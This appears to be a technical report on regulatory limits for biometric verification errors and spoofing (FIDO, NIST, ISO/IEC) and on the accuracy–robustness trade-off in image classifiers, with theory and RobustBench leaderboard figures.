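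FIDO simulated the effect for a test with 298,900 comparisons between different people. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, a plain count would allow 29 false accepts. The 80% bound allows 23, or about 1 in 13,000, and a 95% bound would allow 17.

For the attack test, the laboratory enrols 15 people and makes a fake of each one for each of 14 attack types, or 210 fakes. It presents every fake ten times. That gives 150 tries per attack type, of which the system may accept at most 10 under the 7% limit or 22 under the 15% limit. The laboratory counts acceptances and makes no allowance for chance. If the 150 tries were independent, the 80% bound used for the other two rates would allow 7 acceptances under the 7% limit, not 10. The 7% limit on attacks is therefore less strict than the 7% limit on false rejects.

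FIDO sorts attacks by the time, skill and equipment they need. Six of the 14 types are level A attacks, which a layperson can carry out within a day, such as printing a photograph from social media or showing it on a phone. Level A also includes deepfakes made from a single picture with a cheap tool, if the attacker plays them on a screen in front of the camera. The other eight types are level B attacks, which take up to a week and some skill, such as paper masks, videos of the owner, and fingers cast in gelatin or silicone from a mould. Four of these eight must suit the product's technology. The test excludes level C attacks, which include silicone masks and 3D-printed faces.

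### A limit for each attack type

An average over attack types can hide a complete failure. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing defences against such fakes, illustrates this with two systems and ten attack types. The first system detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, for an average of 90%. The second detects 85% of every type. Despite the first system's higher average, an attacker who discovers the tenth type can get past it every time. The standard adds that the first system would be better if something else stopped attackers from using that type.

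If FIDO set a 15% limit on the average across its 14 attack types, a product could accept every attack of two types, because those 300 tries are 14.3% of the 2,100 total. FIDO instead allows at most 22 acceptances for each type. A product must therefore meet all 14 attack limits and both accuracy limits at the same operating point.

For face verification, FIDO adds an overall limit of 4%. The limit for each type alone would allow 10 acceptances for each of the 14 types, or 140 in total, while the overall limit allows 84, an average of six per type. (One passage requires less than 4%, which would mean 83.) A product can come close to 7% on a few types only if it does much better on the others.

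Some vendors report results far below these limits. iProov (2025), a face verification company, says its product earned FIDO's face verification certificate with an IAPAR of 0%. The certificate makes this figure more informative, because the product must also have kept false rejects within 5% or 7% at the same operating point. Without that requirement, a strict enough threshold could always produce 0%. However, the editors of FIDO's requirements include someone from iProov, so the companies under test help write the limits.

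### NIST's version

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets limits on the same three kinds of error in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover online identity services, including those of federal agencies. One volume covers signing in, and another covers identity proofing, in which new users prove who they are.

For signing in, NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups. It only recommends a false non-match rate below 5% and an IAPAR below 7%. These limits match those of BioLevel 2+, probably not by coincidence, since Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that NIST made its accuracy requirement stricter to align with newer standards. Because the limit on false non-matches is only a recommendation, a system that turned away a fifth of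 its users could still comply. This matters less because NIST also requires a non-biometric alternative for every user.

For identity proofing, NIST makes all three limits mandatory when the service collects the biometric remotely: a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a false non-match rate of 1% and an IAPAR below 7%. No demographic group may have error rates more than 25% worse than the overall population. For example, if the system wrongly rejects 0.6% of comparisons overall, it may wrongly reject at most 0.75% for any group. NIST requires one fixed threshold here as well, and notes that changing it for each group isn't feasible. FIDO's test for demographic differences is optional, with a limit of 6% false rejects for each group by age, gender and skin tone.

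NIST's 1% covers fewer kinds of error than FIDO's 5% or 7%, so it is less strict than it looks. A false non-match is an error in comparing two faces, while FIDO's false rejects also include owners whom the system mistakes for fakes. In a worked example by ID R&D, which sells software for detecting fakes, the fake detector wrongly rejects 420 of 10,000 genuine faces. The comparison software receives the other 9,580 and wrongly rejects 5. The false non-match rate is 0.05%, but the system as a whole rejects 4.25% of genuine users.

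Read literally, NIST's limit would allow this system's fake detector to be many times more aggressive, because the owners it blocked would not count as false non-matches. A joint requirement should therefore measure ordinary errors on the whole system's final decision, including its defences, as FIDO does.

NIST's second draft set the attack limit for signing in at 15%, as quoted in comments from FaceTec, another face verification company. FaceTec asked for 0.0 instead, and NIST settled on 7%. No test could establish a rate of zero. If a system accepts none of 150 independent attack attempts, the laboratory can conclude with 80% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1.1%. A zero limit would also give vendors a reason to reject ever more genuine users, and NIST's sign-in rules advise against this but don't prohibit it.

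### RIAPAR: both errors in one number

The 2023 edition of the ISO/IEC standard added a measure that combines the two sides, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR). It is the sum of accepted attacks and false rejects at one fixed threshold:

$$\text{RIAPAR}=\text{IAPAR}+\text{FRR},$$

where FRR is the false reject rate. In ID R&D's example, the system also faces 1,000 attacks. Four get past the fake detector, and three of those match their target, for an IAPAR of 0.3%. RIAPAR is then 0.3% + 4.25% = 4.55%.

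The word "relative" makes more sense in an older form of the formula. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020), a study of attackers who use makeup to look like someone else, credits it to Scherhag and colleagues and writes it as

$$1+\big(\text{IAPMR}-(1-\text{FNMR})\big).$$

IAPMR is the earlier name for IAPAR, and 1 − FNMR is the share of genuine comparisons that match. The formula compares how often attackers succeed with how often genuine users do. A result of 100% means that the system accepts both equally often and so can't tell them apart, as happens when it accepts everybody or rejects everybody.

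This makes RIAPAR a good check on claims of perfect security. ID R&D welcomes it for that reason and calls it mandatory, although the standard's conformance clause doesn't list the subclause that introduces it. As a legal limit, it would have the same weakness as the averages in the first section, because false rejects usually make up most of the sum and a vendor can improve its score by making the system less secure. If ID R&D loosened its system's threshold until false rejects fell to 1.5% and accepted attacks rose tenfold to 3%, RIAPAR would improve slightly, from 4.55% to 4.5%.

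### Copies, not perturbations

FIDO's attack test covers a much narrower threat than robust accuracy does. The laboratory presents physical fakes of a person's biometric traits, and it must give the vendor the recipes and materials for them well in advance. It does not search for the input that the system handles worst, as an attacker does when computing an adversarial perturbation. The ten tries with each fake differ only through natural variation in how the tester presents it.

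An IAPAR of 7% therefore applies only to the fakes the laboratory tried. ISO/IEC warn that error rates for one set of fakes don't carry over to another, and that a different tester may get different results even with the same type of fake. Varying the material's age, thickness, moisture or mixture could produce tens of thousands of types of fake finger. In comments on an early NIST draft, the Biometrics Security iTC complained that the relevant clause of the standard's 2017 edition mainly defines metrics and gives little guidance on running the test. FIDO supplies much of that guidance by fixing the numbers of people, fakes and tries.

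The limit also applies to a single try. FIDO lets users of a face verification service try up to five times, and the laboratory switches off such caps during testing. If each try with a good fake had an independent 7% chance of success, at least one of five tries would succeed about 30% of the time. Real tries with the same fake are probably not independent, so the true figure could be quite different.

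An attacker who wants to change individual pixels will usually use an injection attack, which bypasses the camera and feeds a file directly into the system. The ISO/IEC standard excludes such attacks. For face verification, FIDO requires the vendor to document its protections and the laboratory to check the documentation, but sets no rate that the system must meet. The BioLevels have no injection requirement. Future versions may add penetration testing, in which the laboratory would try to break in.

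A practical reason for the difference is that printed photographs and phone screens change slowly, so a list of tests stays useful for years, whereas tools for forging video improve quickly. NIST goes further than FIDO here, requiring identity services to look for virtual cameras and signs of manipulation, test their detection software on known forgeries, and disclose on request how many it misses. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, has since added injection attack detection to its criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. But NIST doesn't limit the share of forgeries that the software may miss, and neither NIST nor FIDO specifies a perturbation budget for injected images.

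## A classification problem where the two minimums conflict

Vendors have earned FIDO's certificates, so its limits on ordinary errors and on successful attacks can both be met. A regulator writing a rule for a new task may have no such evidence, and could require a pair of minimums for accuracy and robustness that no classifier can meet. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple problem in which some pairs are unattainable, and proved where the limit lies.

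### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each input in the problem has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features, which are just numbers. The strong feature x₁ equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1).$$

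Suppose p is 0.95 and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03. The sign of the strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time, and the sign of a single weak feature only about 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. A classifier therefore needs the weak features to get much above 95% accuracy.

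Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is 2η. If the label is +1, the attacker lowers each weak feature by 0.06, so their average centres on −0.03 instead of 0.03. A classifier that uses the average is now right about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature was +1 or −1 before the attack, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign.

A better classifier can't avoid this by detecting the attack, because the altered weak features have exactly the distribution they would have for the opposite label.

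The proof uses this fact. Let A be a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is right, and B its error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is wrong, both averaged over the two labels. Then

$$\text{clean error}=pA+(1-p)B.$$

After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks just like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier gives such inputs the other class's label except in a share B of cases, so it is right about the attacked input only with probability B. By the same reasoning, it is right about an attacked input whose strong feature is wrong only with probability A. Since p is at least one half,

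$$\text{accuracy under attack}=pB+(1-p)A\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\big[pA+(1-p)B\big].$$

The term in square brackets is the clean error, so if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ.

| Clean accuracy required | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

No classifier can satisfy a rule that requires 99% clean and 50% robust accuracy here. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both for any budget below 1, so it satisfies a rule that requires 95% on both. It also satisfies the model clause from the first section, which requires 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy. A classifier that tosses a coin whenever the strong feature and the weak average disagree would get about 97.5% clean and 47.5% robust accuracy, close to the ceiling.

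The attacker in the proof needs to know the true label but nothing about the classifier, so a regulator couldn't make the rule possible to satisfy by assuming an attacker who has no access to the weights. A smaller budget would make the minimums of 99% and 50% achievable. If the attacker may change each feature by only 0.01 instead of 0.06, the weak average alone gives 99.9% clean and 97.7% robust accuracy.

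### Weak features in real pictures

Real pictures seem to contain weak features too. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier had nonzero weights even on pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one had zero weight on every pixel whose correlation with the label fell below a certain threshold.

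*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* reports something similar for CIFAR-10. It splits the pictures into 3,072 directions, ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. The last 1,024 directions contain 0.02% of the variation, too little for any robust classifier to use. A standard network given only those directions still labelled about 39% of test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Directions 513 to 3,072 contain about 2% of the variation, and a standard network given only these reached about 85%.

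This doesn't show that robust classifiers must be inaccurate on such pictures, because the large variations might also be enough to identify the label. In the constructed problem, the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, so it isn't enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, still uses a problem of this type to explain the trade-off.

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, looked for a condition that doesn't depend on one invented distribution. The idea is that robustness requires giving up some accuracy if every nearly optimal predictor changes sharply under small changes to its input. For classification, much of this follows from the definition of robust accuracy. If an attacker could change the label on 60% of inputs for every classifier with 99% clean accuracy, none of those classifiers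 could have more than 40% robust accuracy. Bahmani's inequalities extend the idea to regression, where the prediction is a number.

The clean and robust error rates must also add up to at least the probability that two labels, drawn independently for the same input, disagree. A regulator could estimate this limit. If two equally good labellers disagreed on 12% of photographs, no classifier could reach 95% on both clean and robust accuracy. The limit comes from ambiguous inputs, so it holds even if the attacker does nothing.

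### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the conflict isn't inherent in image classification. They prove that if every two inputs from different classes lie more than twice the budget apart, some classifier has 100% clean and 100% robust accuracy.

The classifier in the proof measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the closest class. An unaltered input is at distance zero from its own class and more than 2ε from every other class. After a change of at most ε, it is within ε of its own class and more than ε from the others, so the label stays the same.

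Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine broad groups of animals). The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance between pictures with different labels.

| Collection | Usual budget | Within the training set | Between test and training sets | Smaller distance ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
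| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

All four ratios are above 2. For the CIFAR-10 pictures, the condition would hold up to a budget of about 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. The figures exclude a handful of bad examples in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, including some animal pictures that appear twice, labeled once as a cat and once as a dog, so that no classifier can get both copies right.

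The classes in Tsipras and colleagues' problem overlap because a normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so the theorem doesn't apply. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

The measurements are weaker evidence for this than they look. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the constructed problem with 10,000 weak features, even the closest two inputs with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, over 60 times the budget of 0.06. The sample would easily pass the separation test, even though no classifier can reach both 99% accuracy and 50% robust accuracy on new inputs from the same problem. With thousands of features, a sample is too sparse to show whether the classes overlap.

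Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured actual pictures and not the whole distribution the pictures came from, but their measurements do show that nothing in these test sets rules out a perfect score. Human vision is further evidence, since small changes to a picture rarely alter what people see in it. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

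### Existence is not a training method

To build the classifier in the proof, a developer would need to know every possible picture of every class, but real developers have only a training set.

The obvious substitute is to give each new picture the label of the nearest training picture. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* calculates how many training pictures are enough for this to work, if a suitable robust classifier exists. For 99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10-sized pictures at a budget of 8/255, the number has about 3,700 digits. This makes the guarantee useless in practice, although far fewer pictures might be enough because real pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures.

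Yang and colleagues also checked whether ordinary neural networks can represent a robust and accurate classifier. They included the test pictures in the training data, which would invalidate a normal experiment but is acceptable when testing only what a network can represent. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% measured robust accuracy. When the test pictures were excluded, an adversarially trained network of the same type labelled about 93% of its training pictures correctly under attack, but only 43.5% of the test pictures. Its clean accuracy on the test set was 83.5%, compared with 93.8% for a standard model.

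The network had enough capacity, but what it learned didn't carry over to new pictures. Better training can narrow this gap. On SVHN, Yang and colleagues added dropout to one robust training method, randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and measured robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, so part of the first network's loss of accuracy was avoidable.

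### Learning to be robust can take more data

In some problems, a perfect robust classifier exists but no training method can find it from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* constructs such a problem for any training set size. The version for 50,000 examples has 22 strong features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. A fixed but randomly chosen rule assigns a label to each of the roughly 4.2 million combinations of strong features. The sign of the tiny feature always equals the label.

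An accurate classifier is trivial to learn because the tiny feature gives the answer. But an attacker can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to apply the rule. The training set covers at most 1.2% of the combinations, and because the rule is random, those examples give no information about the rest. Averaged over the possible rules, every training method gets less than 51% robust accuracy. Yet the classes are well separated, and a classifier that applied the rule would always be right.

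Real labels follow patterns, so the conflict should be less severe. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied an easier problem with two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points, one per class. A single training example is usually enough for 99% clean accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy, the number of examples must grow roughly as ε²√d, where ε is the attack budget and d is the number of features. Doubling the attack budget quadruples the data needed, and having a hundred times as many features requires about ten times as much data. With substantially less data, every training method does little better than guessing under attack.

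In another of Schmidt and colleagues' problems, every feature is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate on clean inputs, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 needs no extra examples, because rounding undoes small changes. They suggest that this is why robustness is fairly easy on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white.

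Adversarial training on too little data can also lower clean accuracy. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a staircase function. The correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, and most inputs are already whole numbers. Standard training on a few examples fits a straight line, which is right for nearly all inputs. Adversarial training also makes the curve flat around each example. With 40 examples, the curve is wrong at many inputs outside the training set, but with 25,000 it is more accurate than the line.

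Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows, and infer that enough data would remove it. Tsipras and colleagues instead found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when data were scarce, especially on MNIST, and hurt it when data were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the disagreement on MNIST to a different starting point for training, and found no loss of clean accuracy on MNIST with the full data. Neither set of experiments shows what would happen on CIFAR-10 with unlimited data.

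The extra data does not need labels. In robust self-training, a standard model labels additional pictures and the robust model learns from them. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues prove in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) that this removes the trade-off completely in linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy compared with ordinary adversarial training.

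Two recent proofs seem to contradict the claim that robustness needs more data. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, show that in the worst case, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. Both papers measure the richness of a model class by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Montasser's proof covers problems where some model in the class is perfectly robust, and Hanneke and Shaeiri's also covers problems where none is.

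The results are compatible because they compare different things. Linear classifiers with d features have a VC dimension of about d, so the worst-case guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to d. In the problem with two clouds, robust learning needs only about √d examples. That seems like a lot because ordinary learning needs only one example there, which is unusually few.

The new guarantees also require a majority vote over many robust models, each trained on a different part of the data. For some very simple classes, any method that outputs a single model from the class fails. Montasser shows the number of models may have to grow exponentially with the VC dimension. The proofs also assume each model is the most robust one possible on its training data, but adversarial training only approximates this.

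### How far the boundary has to move

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, study two-class problems in which a developer can choose any classifier. They compare the classifier with the highest possible clean accuracy to the one with the highest possible robust accuracy. Each classifier divides the input space into two regions, and they prove an upper bound on how far apart the two divisions can be.

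The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart the two classifiers' "+1" regions are. It is the largest distance from a point in either region to the nearest point in the other. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most a constant times √ε, where ε is the budget, if the boundary of the most accurate classifier may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if that boundary is smooth. The proof assumes that the more likely label becomes clearly more likely as one moves away from the boundary.

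Morris and colleagues call this distance geometric accuracy, but it differs from the share of correct labels. In the problem with 10,000 weak features, suppose the classifier answers +1 when the weak average is above 0. Raising this threshold to 0.03 moves the boundary by only 0.03, which is small compared with each weak feature's standard deviation of 1. But half the inputs labelled +1 are then on the wrong side, and clean accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 75%. The same shift would barely change clean accuracy if few inputs lay near the boundary.

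The theorem also gives no figure for robust accuracy. The most robust classifier possible may still fail on many inputs. A regulator therefore can't use the theorem to show that a particular pair of minimums is attainable.

With a finite training set, the number of examples used in the proof grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features and a budget of 0.1, it is on the order of 10¹⁵, ignoring constants.

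The bound derived above holds for every classifier, so a richer model class would not help in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. Morris and colleagues, however, describe that example as one about linear classifiers when they contrast their result with earlier work on simple model classes. Their description fits a 2019 example by Nakkiran, in which linear classifiers can't be both accurate and robust but more complex ones can.

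### What could make a pair unattainable

If no system meets both proposed minimums, the cause may be the data distribution, the model class or the amount of training data, and a standard-setter should respond differently to each.

If the classes overlap within the budget, as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, better training won't resolve the conflict. The standard-setter has to lower a minimum, reduce the budget or require better inputs, such as a second camera. Disagreement between labellers is a warning sign of overlap. A separation test on a sample can't rule out overlap.

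A limit in the model class should show up during training, because the classifier can't fit even its training data under attack. The developer can then try a larger or different model. Networks already fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly, so this limit isn't the main obstacle there. It could still matter when the model has to be small enough to run on a device with a small chip.

When a classifier does well under attack on its training data but badly on new inputs, the most likely causes are too little data or a poor training method. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 show this pattern. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* found that each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy. In such cases, a standard-setter could start with a lower minimum and raise it on a schedule. For a rare cancer, though, the extra images may not exist, and the schedule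 would have to depend on how many images hospitals can collect.

An authority applying the EU AI Act could use the same evidence when a provider says it had to give up accuracy for robustness. It could ask for clean and robust accuracy on the training and test data, and for the same figures after training on half the data. If robust accuracy were still rising steeply with more data, the provider would have a weak case for calling the loss of accuracy unavoidable.

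## The accuracy cost measured in 186 robust image classifiers

To see whether a pair of minimums is attainable, a standard-setter can start with the models researchers have already built. For image classifiers, the best public record is RobustBench, the ranking used as an example in the first section. Each of its leaderboards includes at most one standard model, so readers can't easily tell how much accuracy the robust models lost. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel calculated that loss for all 186 robust models on four of the leaderboards.

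### What RobustBench records

Each of the four leaderboards has a fixed set of pictures, a norm and a budget. Two use CIFAR-10, one with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the other with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The third uses CIFAR-100, which has similar small pictures in 100 categories, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the fourth uses ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The budgets come from earlier research and were chosen so that no permitted change should alter the correct label. Croce and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole model.

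The RobustBench team runs AutoAttack on each model instead of relying on the developers' results. Each entry gives the model's clean accuracy, its accuracy under AutoAttack, the type of network and whether its developers used extra training data. If someone finds an attack that lowers a model's accuracy more than AutoAttack does, the team adds the lower figure as the "best known" robust accuracy. The AutoAttack and "best known" figures are both measured robust accuracy.

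The team excludes models whose output doesn't respond to tiny changes in the input, models that use randomness, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each picture. These designs often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. But some randomised classifiers are robust, so it may still be possible to meet a pair of minimums for accuracy and robustness that no listed model meets.

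### Which standard model to compare with

Bunzel calculates the accuracy gap against several reference models, mostly from Papers with Code, a website that collected published benchmark results.

The gap between a robust model and the best standard model is the accuracy a user would give up by choosing the robust model over the most accurate one available. The median standard model is meant to represent a more typical alternative, but it is hardly typical on CIFAR-10, where the list has only about 20 entries and their median accuracy is 98.9%. The ImageNet list has 105 entries, with accuracies from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the lowest come from models that learned from one or a few examples.

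A third comparison sets each robust model against the best standard model up to the year the robust model appeared. This is fairer to old robust models and close to the comparison an authority would need if it judged a product by the state of the art at the time. The results change little, because standard models had already reached 99.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2019.

None of these references isolates the accuracy lost to the defence, since the robust model may simply use a weaker network. Bunzel therefore also compares each robust model with a standard model of the same architecture (network design). This would help an authority decide whether a provider's loss of accuracy came from the defence or from the choice of network.

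### The average cost

The table gives the averages for each track, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Track | Models | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to best of same year | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −11.9 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −7.7 | −3.5 |
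| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −29.4 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −17.8 | −8.5 |

On ImageNet, the average robust model is 17.9 points less accurate than the best standard model but only 8.5 points less accurate than a standard model with the same architecture. Over half of the 17.9-point gap therefore comes from using weaker architectures rather than from the defence.

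Bunzel found a standard model to compare with 184 of the 186 robust models, but 94 of these comparisons use a stand-in with a related architecture rather than the same one. For example, many leading CIFAR-10 models use WideResNet-70-16 (the numbers describe the network's depth and width). Nobody had published the accuracy of a standard version, so Bunzel used the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has an accuracy of 95.34%. Three robust models on the ℓ2 track beat this stand-in by up to 0.4 points. None of the nine ℓ2 models with an exact match beats its standard counterpart, and they are 4.0 points less accurate on average.

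The mean gap of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 is almost certainly too high. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its stand-in. That implies the stand-in has 95.34% accuracy, which is its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task with only ten categories. The largest CIFAR-100 gap, 34.48 points, also implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. Nine of the 38 CIFAR-100 models contain a WideResNet-70-16. Comparing all nine instead with the 80.75% that Bunzel gives for a standard WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 would reduce the mean gap to about 14.0 points, which is also the average for the ten models with exact matches.

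### The ten most robust models

Averages over a whole track include models from as early as 2018, and four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the ℓ∞ track have less than 2% robust accuracy. A regulator would care more about the best current models. Bunzel gives separate averages for the ten models on each track with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack. The median in this table excludes standard models that used extra training data.

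| Track | Clean accuracy of the ten (%) | Gap to best | Gap to median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.65 | −5.85 | −5.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 93.80 | −5.70 | −4.90 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 74.87 | −21.21 | −15.13 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 77.94 | −13.06 | −4.56 |

On every track, the ten most robust models are also more accurate on unaltered pictures than the average robust model. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, the difference is about six percentage points. This doesn't mean that the trade-off has disappeared, because the leading models tend to be larger and to have more training data, which can raise accuracy on both unaltered and attacked pictures. Seeing the trade-off requires keeping the network and the data fixed and changing only the defence, as in an experiment described below.

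On each of the four tracks, the model with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack uses MeanSparse, an operation that developers add to a network after training. Stronger attacks later lowered these models' robust accuracy by 2.2 to 3.2 points, and they lost first place on every track. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the MeanSparse model fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, behind another model at 73.71%. The feasibility test below therefore uses the best known figures.

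### Three pairs of minimums on CIFAR-10

Suppose a standard-setter is considering three joint requirements for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The first, from the model clause, is 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy. The second is 93% clean and 70% robust, and the third is 95% clean and 70% robust.

Of the 98 robust models on the leaderboard, 18 meet the first pair, 5 meet the second and none meets the third. The table lists all 18.

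| Model | Year | Clean accuracy (%) | Best known robust accuracy (%) | Strictest pair met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 93 and 70 |
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.60 | 73.10 | 93 and 70 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 2024 | 93.11 | 71.59 | 93 and 70 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 93.27 | 71.07 | 93 and 70 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 93.25 | 70.69 | 93 and 70 |
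| MixedNUTS | 2024 | 95.19 | 69.71 | 90 and 60 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.24 | 68.94 | 90 and 60 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 2024 | 95.23 | 68.06 | 90 and 60 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2024 | 92.16 | 67.73 | 90 and 60 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2023 | 92.44 | 67.31 | 90 and 60 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2021 | 92.23 | 66.56 | 90 and 60 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 | 91.10 | 65.87 | 90 and 60 |
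| WideResNet-A4 | 2022 | 91.58 | 65.79 | 90 and 60 |
| WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE block | 2021 | 93.73 | 64.20 | 90 and 60 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2023 | 93.69 | 63.89 | 90 and 60 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 2021 | 91.47 | 62.83 | 90 and 60 |
| WideResNet-34-R with averaged weights | 2021 | 91.23 | 62.54 | 90 and 60 |
| WideResNet-34-R | 2021 | 90.56 | 61.56 | 90 and 60 |

Another 15 models reach 60% robust accuracy but miss the minimum for clean accuracy. A rule that set only a robustness minimum would have accepted them, including one with 86.53% clean accuracy.

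MixedNUTS, a hybrid of a standard and a robust network, narrowly misses the third pair of minimums, 95% clean accuracy and 70% robust accuracy. It has 95.19% clean accuracy and 70.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so it would pass if AutoAttack were the only test. But an attack adapted to the hybrid lowered its robust accuracy to 69.71%, which is 29 images short of the minimum in a test set of 10,000. The 95% minimum is also hard to meet by itself, since RobustBench's standard model for CIFAR-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy.

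The leaderboard has no entries from after 2024, and a newer model meets the third pair, 95% clean accuracy and 70% accuracy under attack. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack for a vision transformer, a type of network that analyses a picture as a set of patches. If stronger attacks lowered its accuracy under attack by about three points, as they did for MeanSparse, it would still pass. A standard-setter who relied on the leaderboard alone would have wrongly concluded that no model could meet the third pair.

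Models have later met pairs that no earlier model did. The closest model from 2019 reaches 89.69% accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy, just short of the first pair on both. A model from October 2020 meets that pair comfortably, but no model met the second pair until 2023. The absence of a model that meets a pair is therefore weak evidence that the pair is impossible, though it is a good reason not to require the pair immediately.

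Even the models that pass might not satisfy the model clause. That clause requires inputs the maker has not seen, but the CIFAR-10 test set is public and researchers have used it for years. The clause also covers every permitted change, not just those the attacks tried.

### Changing the norm or the pictures

Many more models pass if the standard-setter replaces the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In the model tables that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, 15 of the 20 models on the ℓ2 track have at least 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy, 6 have at least 93% and 70%, and 4 have at least 95% and 70%. The most robust of these four has 95.54% clean and 84.97% robust accuracy.

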